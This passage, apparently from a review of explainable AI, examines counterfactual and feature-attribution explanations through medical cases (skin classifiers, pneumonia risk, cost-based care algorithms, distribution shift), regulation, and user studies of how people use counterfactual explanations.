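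The comparison favours methods that search for small changes, as Kelly and colleagues' method does. Their method also gives up realism, which they consider unnecessary for an audit. If slightly brightening a rectangle changes the classifier's output from "no tumour" to "tumour", the classifier is certainly sensitive there, but a doctor may be unable to say what the change represents. The altered image could be close to an adversarial example. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

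DeGrave's pairs hold up fairly well against the objection. The researchers ran the classifier on both images in every pair, so the difference in score comes from the classifier itself. The generator influences which differences appear and how often, so the counts don't measure how strongly each feature affects the score. Retraining a generator produced the same kinds of difference. Generators may be most useful for suggesting features that researchers then test by editing real images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour. They could not do this for most features, because no existing tool reliably changes a pigment network and nothing else.

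Even an accurate account of how a classifier works may contain no information about the disease. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes similar work at Google. One model estimated haemoglobin, a protein in blood, from photographs of the eye, and its estimates were lower when eyeliner was thicker. The likely confounder is sex, since women wear more makeup and tend to have less haemoglobin. Removing the eyeliner would change the estimate but not the person's haemoglobin level. Another model associated high blood sugar with pale eyelid margins, which might be a real but little-studied sign of diabetes. The images alone aren't enough to distinguish a confounded association from a real sign of disease, so Google had a panel of clinicians and social scientists review them. An experiment would resolve the question, but as Boge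 and Mosig point out, researchers usually can't alter a patient to match a counterfactual image.

For the skin classifiers, the input counterfactuals are enough to justify asking developers why a change of lighting alters their app's diagnosis, and whether its advertised accuracy was measured on images like those that customers take. Explaining how the dependence arose would require a causal model of the training data. One clinic may have had both a camera that produced pinker images and fewer melanomas, but the audit doesn't establish this or show that the tint harmed any patient. DeGrave and colleagues want regulators to check that test images reflect the cameras, lighting and skin tones a product will be used with.

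An audit like this also depends on access to the models. The researchers extracted the two apps' models from their Android installation files, but the developers of some other prominent classifiers declined to share theirs.

### Pneumonia and the missing treatment

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, and one of its rules stated that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than of other patients. A slide from a talk by Caruana (2017) adds that people with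 asthma often seek care sooner. The causal graph has these paths:

- asthma → death, which raises the risk
- asthma → intensive care → death, which lowers it
- asthma → earlier treatment → death, which also lowers it

The data contain only the combined effect. Caruana and colleagues list the 46 inputs, which cover the patient's history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. None of them records the treatment that followed. Two very different accounts would therefore produce the same records. In this invented example, 11 percent of patients without asthma die:

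| Account | Deaths among asthma patients in the records | Deaths if they had received ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma protects people, and everyone receives ordinary care | 5% | 5% |
| Asthma raises the risk to 20%, and intensive care cuts it to 5% | 5% | 20% |

Sending asthma patients home would do no harm under the first account but could quadruple their death rate under the second. Collecting the same 46 inputs from more patients would not show which account is right. Recording each patient's treatment would help, but perhaps not enough. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the data would include none who received ordinary care, and if a few did receive ordinary care, they were probably the mildest cases.

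Feature attribution would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. An input counterfactual would show that the same patient without asthma has a higher predicted risk. Both are true of the model, and either could have alerted a doctor, but neither explains why the model learned this pattern. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a 2017 talk, the team asked its doctors about the rule, and they replied that the pattern was probably real because most such patients were probably admitted at once. The causal graph seems to rest on the doctors' knowledge of normal practice, not on an analysis of treatment records.

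Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) argues that a model with the asthma pattern is good for health insurers but needs repair before it is used to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to predict outcomes under the care patients now receive, whereas a hospital deciding whom to admit is about to change that care and so needs to know the effect of an intervention.

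The project's neural network was more accurate than logistic regression on one of its datasets, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, but the team rejected it. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they feared it had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, the network might have rated them as low risk too.

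Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable additive model on records of 14,199 patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for black-box random forests. It contained the asthma pattern too, and predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients were also treated earlier or more intensively.

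With such a model, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If asthma patients are in more danger than others, deleting the term leaves their predicted risk too low. Redrawing it requires an estimate of that danger from a source other than these data. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the new model might instead lower the predicted risk for related inputs such as wheezing.

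The team caught the problem before using any model on patients. If a hospital had sent asthma patients home because of the model's predictions, the developers would have had to explain why they used predictions of deaths under existing care to guide changes to that care. The hospital would have had to explain why nobody asked its doctors about the pattern. Asking for these explanations doesn't require proof that the model caused a particular death, which would be much harder to establish.

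### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. They choose the patients with commercial algorithms that, by industry estimates, score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

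The algorithm doesn't use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues tested it by asking whether a given score means the same thing for both groups:

average of Y among White patients with score R = average of Y among Black patients with score R

Y can be any outcome. The result depends on which one is chosen:

| Patients compared | Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | Cost that year | $5,147 | $4,995 |
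| Top 5 percent of scores | Cost that year | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm is close to fair when judged by cost, but not when judged by illness. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The explanation lies in what the developers trained the algorithm to predict. The score is a forecast of medical spending, and spending depends on the care people receive as well as on how ill they are. The causal path is:

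- illness → care received → cost → score → place in the programme
- race → barriers to care → care received

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence on other barriers: transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The strongest evidence is a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that they took up more preventive care with a Black doctor. The trial varied which doctor each patient saw, not the patient's race, so it avoids the dispute over whether race can be a cause.

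An explanation of the score would show none of this. Feature attribution would give race no share because it isn't an input, and would probably give large shares to past spending and diagnoses. An input counterfactual might show that a patient with higher past costs would have qualified. Both explanations would be correct, and both would suggest that the algorithm was working as intended. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with patients' health, which is the kind of outcome testing that sceptics of explanation recommend. They could then use the causal path to identify what to repair.

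To test the repair, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the same kinds of data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The group selected by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1 percent of total spending, compared with 16.5 percent for the group selected by cost, which a health system that mainly wants to save money would consider a drawback.

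"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" simulated replacing healthier White patients above the algorithm's risk threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of patients automatically identified for extra care rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, the paper's best-known result. This shows the size of the unfairness, but no developer could promise the same increase, because the simulation uses the illnesses patients turned out to have rather than predictions of them.

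Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. By the researchers' test, that difference could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9 percent would have been Black.

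The developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for choosing to predict cost, though it could reply that cost was the industry's standard target and that its forecasts were accurate. The health system also made a choice when it treated a cost forecast as a measure of need. Both also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme. Predicting illness instead of cost doesn't test that assumption, because it concerns the effect of an intervention.

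### Dividing a rise in error among its causes

A model can also fail when a second hospital starts using it, because of differences in the patients, the equipment or the way outcomes arise. Its formula stays the same, so an identical patient record produces the same feature attribution and the same input counterfactual at both hospitals.

Zhang and colleagues divide the rise in error among what they call mechanisms. Each mechanism is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, such as patients' ages, or their vital signs at a given age. The method has three steps:

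1. Choose a group of mechanisms and imagine that only these change to the new hospital's version.
2. Estimate the model's error in that imaginary population by reweighting patients from the old hospital. Patients count for more if the changed mechanisms would make people like them more common. The weights come from classifiers trained to tell the two hospitals' records apart.
3. Repeat for every group, and use the Shapley formula to give each mechanism its average contribution.

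Suppose a model predicts that an outcome Y equals a measure of severity, X. At the old hospital, X has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Y = X + noise with a variance of 1, so the average squared error is 1. Patients at the new hospital are sicker, so X has a mean of 2 with the same variance. The relationship also changes to Y = 0.5 × X + noise, perhaps because treatment is better. The average squared error is now 0.25 × (2² + 1) + 1 = 2.25.

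| What changes | Error | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patients | 1 | 0 |
| Only the link between X and Y | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 2.25 | 1.25 |

The change in patients adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. The change in the link adds 0.25 if it comes first and 1.25 if it comes second, so its share is 0.75. The shares add up to the full rise of 1.25 but, as with a refused loan, they don't show how much a repair would help. Retraining the model to predict 0.5 × X would remove the whole rise, and restoring the old mix of patients would remove 1.

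Zhang and colleagues used records from American intensive care units to simulate moving a model to new hospitals. They trained the model to predict deaths at four Midwestern hospitals and applied it to four Southern ones, using only 250 patients from the Southern hospitals. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, rose by 0.0366. The patients' ages accounted for 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5 percent.

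The researchers already knew that age was a cause, because they had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a larger difference. The result is therefore a check that the method can find a planted cause, and weaker evidence that it can find an unknown one. Based on the finding, they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, which improved performance in the South by 10.8 percent and cut the gap between the regions by 36.6 percent. This also worked better than retraining on the Southern patients alone or on both regions together, since 250 patients are too few to learn much from. The gap shrank by more than the share attributed to age, and the small example shows why this is possible.

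Zhang and colleagues assumed a causal graph based on earlier work that had searched for one in the same data. When they gave the method a wrong graph in a simulation, it attributed the failure to more mechanisms. The reweighting also fails if the new hospital has kinds of patients that the old one didn't have.

These limits matter for deciding who is responsible. If the patients' ages explain the drop, the developer should have tested on a wider population. If the vital signs differ because of the monitors, the hospital or the equipment supplier may be better placed to fix the problem. But the size of the drop can't show which graph is right, so a party that dislikes the share of the drop attributed to it could propose another graph. Unless the parties agree on the graph, the shares are a poor basis for settling a dispute, though they are still a good guide to what to investigate first.

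### Applications since 2025

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to brain scans. Its models outline the damage that multiple sclerosis causes. The data are scans of 53 patients from four centres, outlined by seven experts. A model's score could fall because another centre's scanner produces different images or because another expert draws the outlines differently.

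When Gordaliza and colleagues trained a model on one expert's outlines and tested it on another's, differences in drawing accounted for 7.4 percentage points of lost overlap and differences in the images for 1.6. When they tested on images from a new centre, differences in the images accounted for 6.5 points and differences in drawing for 2.6. The pattern is as expected, but most of the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so relying on the figures for a single hospital would be unwise. The researchers also say the method still needs testing on artificial data where the true causes are known.

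The first experiment raises the question of what counts as a failure. If two experts outline the same damage differently, a model trained on one expert's outlines will score badly against the other's, even though it is no worse at finding disease. The remedy is for the experts to agree on how to outline damage, and it would be a mistake to blame the developer.

Other researchers try to do without a detailed causal graph. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out that a small fall in accuracy, such as from 85 to 83 percent, can hide a serious decline for one group of patients. Their method first tests whether accuracy has declined unacceptably for any sufficiently large group, either because the group's inputs changed or because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. If so, it tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain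 the decline.

The method flags every small set of variables that the data don't rule out as an explanation. It makes fewer assumptions than Zhang's approach, but a test with little data can rule out very few explanations, so the list of candidates may be long. Singh and colleagues rely on a human expert to check which are the real causes.

Sometimes the way data is recorded changes, rather than the patients. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there produce different readings for the same patient. The hospital would have to convert the readings or retrain the model on them, since collecting data from more patients of a certain age would not fix the problem.

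*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) considers changes in what information staff record and when. In Caruana's pneumonia data, patients with no result for a blood test of kidney function had a lower predicted risk, apparently because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. If a hospital began testing everyone, this sign of good health would disappear, even though the patients had not changed.

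### What regulators expect

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, reports that clinicians and regulators increasingly demand explanations of AI decisions. Official requirements mostly call for giving doctors enough information to use a system properly, and don't specify how its decisions must be explained. In joint principles published in 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, how they developed it, how well it performs and, "when available", its logic, a qualification that allows for black-box systems.

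American law gives some developers a stronger reason to explain their software's recommendations. Since 2016, it has exempted certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the exemption doesn't cover skin classifiers. For a model like the pneumonia one, a list of the inputs behind each recommendation might let a doctor notice that asthma had lowered the predicted risk, but it wouldn't show that intensive care was the reason.

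The European Union's AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Developers must make such systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which would delay this duty.

The act's separate right to an explanation of an individual decision applies only to listed uses, and a system is not covered just because it is a medical device. The list includes emergency triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A public health service that chose patients with a cost-based score might therefore owe them an explanation of the main elements of the decision. It could truthfully say that past spending and diagnoses counted most. To discover the bias, a patient would also need to know that the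 score predicts cost, and to know how ill other people with the same score are.

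## What people understand and do when given a counterfactual

A true explanation can still fail if its recipient misunderstands it. Supporters say counterfactuals have an advantage here because people naturally ask why one thing happened instead of another, but psychologists' findings support this only in part. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports that people look at one picture on a screen when they hear a plain causal statement and at several when they hear a counterfactual, which suggests that they are comparing possibilities. This may help them think harder about a decision, but it takes effort. When people reflect on an imagined bad event, they come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones.

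Researchers have seldom tested counterfactual explanations on users. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on the subject, which found that only 21 percent included any user testing. The tests also measure different things. A person may feel satisfied with an explanation, or trust the system more because of it, without being any better at predicting what the system will do.

### Predicting the verdict of a drink-driving app

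Warren and colleagues tested 127 people online with a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses five inputs: units of alcohol drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach is full. Participants guessed the app's verdict on 40 invented people and saw the correct answer after each guess. They then judged 40 more without feedback.

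During the first phase, one group also saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw what the paper calls causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. These explanations are sentences with "because" and don't use a causal model. A third group saw only the verdict.

| Group | Correct guesses | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
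|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" sentence | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group guessed significantly better than the group that saw only verdicts, but not significantly better than the "because" group. No group learned very much compared with random guessing, which would be right 50 percent of the time. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied and more trusting than the "because" group, but its difference from the verdict-only group could be due to chance. People may simply have disliked the "because" sentences, which repeated a number they could already see.

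The type of input made a clearer difference. Between the two phases, people got better at judging cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, which have only two values. They did not improve on units of alcohol, weight or drinking time, which are numerical. The pattern was similar in all three groups, so it seems to come from practice and not from the explanations. Most of what a lender looks at, such as income and debt, is of the harder, numerical kind.

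### Ranges instead of single values

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input instead of one value, and any combination within the ranges would change the decision. In the loan example, the ranges could be 1.5 to 1.7 for income and 0.3 to 0.5 for expenditure.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared intervals with single counterfactuals. They recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a ten-input model. They randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, SHAP values, single counterfactuals or intervals. The counterfactuals described a house that the model would value at 50,000 less.

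For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction and the explanation before estimating the true price. The interval group's estimates were significantly closer to the true price than those of the group without explanations. The other two explanation groups' estimates were not, but the three explanation groups did not differ significantly from one another. For the next 20 houses, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. None of the three kinds of explanation made these guesses significantly better.

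Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are better for understanding the model. The second task seems to test that more directly, and intervals gave no benefit there. The interval group may have done better on the first task just by staying closer to the prediction on the screen.

For the last 30 houses, participants chose between their own estimate and the model's, and the interval group chose the model's significantly more often than the group without explanations. When the researchers hid three of the ten inputs, this difference disappeared, and every group relied on the model most of the time. Participants' own estimates tended to be worse than the model's, so relying on it was usually sensible. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether intervals would also make people follow a bad model.

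Giving people more control over the explanations may not help either. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a model with unnamed inputs behaved. Some could choose which inputs the counterfactual search should favour or leave alone. The others had fixed or random settings. The students with control understood the model no better and were no more satisfied, and they reported the most mental effort and frustration. Those with fixed settings were the most likely to say they understood the algorithm. But the students were adjusting a search, which is harder to grasp than typing a new income into a form and seeing the decision.

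### Following a counterfactual too closely

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) examined what people do with an explanation when they plan a second application. Participants played career counsellors advising students whom a model had rejected for a paid internship. The model scored four skills, each rated zero to five stars. The counsellor chose courses to raise the ratings, and had to get the student accepted as soon as possible because the student was at risk of eviction.

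The model had no information about the course timetable. In some cases, a student could take the courses the explanation identified within two semesters. In others, those courses took three semesters, although a different set would have worked in two. The timetable stood in for a real applicant's circumstances, such as childcare, that a lender's data don't include.

All three experiments used a ranked list of the three most important skills as the comparison. About 100 people took part in each. In the table, the figure for the ranked list comes second.

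| Explanation compared with the ranked list | Accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts | Preferred it to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart of each skill's importance | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

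A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the acceptance rate, and it delayed students by almost half a semester when the timetable conflicted with it. Most participants chose exactly the courses it implied. With the ranked list, they more often skipped the most important skill if its courses came too late, and made up for it with other skills. Showing two counterfactuals improved acceptance considerably, but people tended to follow one of them even when both were slow. If one was quick, they usually found it and took about a fifth of a semester less than with the ranked list.

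Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to the time taken, which counts only the plans that succeeded. An applicant who cares more about being accepted than about how soon could reasonably choose two counterfactuals. The ranked list may also have been more useful than a real refusal notice, because it showed which skills most influenced the model. A US lender may instead list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short.

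About three-quarters of participants preferred each alternative to the ranked list, including the two that slowed students down without significantly improving their chances. Participants liked the exact numbers. A lender that chose its explanations based on customers' preferences could therefore pick one that serves them worse.

### Preferences after an approval and a refusal

Preferences also depend on the decision. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues expected most people to dislike counterfactuals, because people would rather hear why something happened than what would have prevented it. After a refusal, however, a counterfactual describes how to get approved.

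Two studies tested which explanations people prefer using conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people choose between products that differ in several ways at once. Here, people chose between explanations that varied in format, length and detail. In the first study, of 216 people, participants preferred a ranking of important inputs to a counterfactual as the explanation for an online advertisement, but had no significant preference between formats for a refused loan. The second study, of 960 people, covered only loans. Participants preferred rankings after an approval and had no significant preference after a refusal.

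This is weaker support for counterfactuals than the 74 percent in the internship experiment, where participants had to act on the explanation and the alternative was a bare list. Ramon and colleagues' participants only had to imagine being the customer. They also tended to prefer explanations with six inputs to those with three, so people may not prefer the shortest counterfactual.

People who make loan decisions may react differently from people who receive them. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 members of the public to approve or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI's stated accuracy was 83 percent, but it was right about only five of the eight applications.

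No kind of explanation improved decisions enough to pass the study's strict statistical test, although counterfactuals came closest. In later exploratory analyses, people who saw counterfactuals were more likely to follow the AI when it was right, and found those cases easier. But they rated their explanations harder to understand than people who saw SHAP values rated theirs. Each counterfactual explanation was a table of three altered applications, which is much more to read than one sentence about John's drinking.

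### Clinicians and wrong advice

A doctor who uses an AI system needs to notice when it is wrong. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested whether people do. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth and rated the movement. An AI system suggested a rating and explained it either by the three most important measurements or by the changes in measurements that would alter the rating.

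When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants relied on it 21 percent less when shown counterfactuals than when shown important measurements. They were still less accurate than they had been without the AI. On a 100-point scale, therapists lost 2.8 points with counterfactuals and 8.6 with important measurements, and laypeople lost 14 and 18.

Participants trusted the system less when it gave counterfactuals (45 out of 100) than when it showed important measurements (74), the reverse of the preferences in the internship experiment. The system was right in only three of eight cases, so the lower score better matched its accuracy. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study, counterfactuals were also more mentally demanding. The study included only seven therapists, so the result needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it.

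A much larger study found that another kind of explanation did not protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 clinicians for *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. They had no AI for two patients, a standard model for three and a deliberately biased model for three.

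The standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. The explanations highlighted parts of an image, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they clearly showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A counterfactual might have made the bias clearer by showing that the diagnosis changed with the patient's age alone, but the study did not test one.

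Other experiments with doctors also found that explanations added little to the influence of the AI's answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients on a screen. The AI's suggestion significantly changed their doses, but also showing how important each input was did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanation was were unrelated to whether it had changed their prescriptions.

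A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further increase was not significant. In another, counterfactual images did better than LIME and a heatmap method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the 118 participants were not medical experts.

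Written explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, reports a study in which laypeople diagnosed images with AI help. Explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 percent when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with the written explanation and by 14.6 percent with the AI's answer alone.

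### Why the results differ

Whether people can check the AI for themselves probably explains much of the disagreement. Lee and Chew's therapists could replay the video and see how far the patient's arm moved. Someone estimating the price of an unfamiliar house has little to compare the model's answer with, and in Röber and colleagues' experiment people relied heavily on the model once some inputs were hidden. Being able to check is not always enough, though, since Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were misled despite having the training to recognise that bone density was irrelevant.

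People also have to decide whether an explanation is worth reading. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that they make this choice strategically, and shows that explanations reduce overreliance in some situations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found a similar effect with counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's answer and are not counterfactuals. Showing them only when a user's trust was high cut overreliance by 10 to 23 percent. Showing them every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

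A person's role also affects how they use a counterfactual. A clinician who sees what would change the AI's answer can consider whether that change should matter, and may then reject the answer. Refused loan applicants can't reject the lender's decision, so they are more likely to treat the same information as an instruction about what to change. This could be why counterfactuals made Lee and Chew's participants more critical and Upadhyay and colleagues' participants less flexible.

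### Reading a counterfactual as advice about the world

An applicant who reads "If your income had been 1.5, we would have approved your loan" may well take it as a prediction about their life, or even a promise, instead of a fact about the lender's rule. Warren and colleagues note that counterfactuals prompt people to think about causes, which helps them see which inputs matter to a system. Thinking about causes could also lead the applicant to assume, wrongly, that a pay rise to 1.5 will be enough to get the loan.

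The internship experiment shows that people readily follow a counterfactual as a plan, but it doesn't show that they misread it in this way. Each course raised only the skill it taught, so a student who reached the ratings in the counterfactual was certain to be accepted. The drink-driving app can't reveal the mistake either, because it uses a standard formula for blood alcohol, so a statement about the app is also roughly true of the drinker.

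An experiment could detect this misreading only if one input affected another. Researchers could tell participants that an applicant's spending rises with pay, then show them the counterfactual. They could then ask whether the lender would have approved an application with an income of 1.5 and an expenditure of 0.5, and whether it would approve this applicant after a pay rise to 1.5. The correct answers are yes to the first and no to the second. Anyone who answers yes to both has mistaken a fact about the lender's rule for a prediction about the applicant. The same experiment could test whether it helps to state the expenditure as well as the income, since "you would need to earn 1.5" omits the condition most likely to fail, that expenditure stays at 0.5.

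These experiments all used simulated decisions. Lee and Chew's videos showed real stroke survivors, and *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked ten clinicians about past hospital cases, but the participants' answers did not affect anyone's treatment. The 2026 review does include some tools that clinicians used in practice. None of the lending experiments followed real borrowers from a refusal to a second application, when applicants would find out if they had misread a counterfactual.
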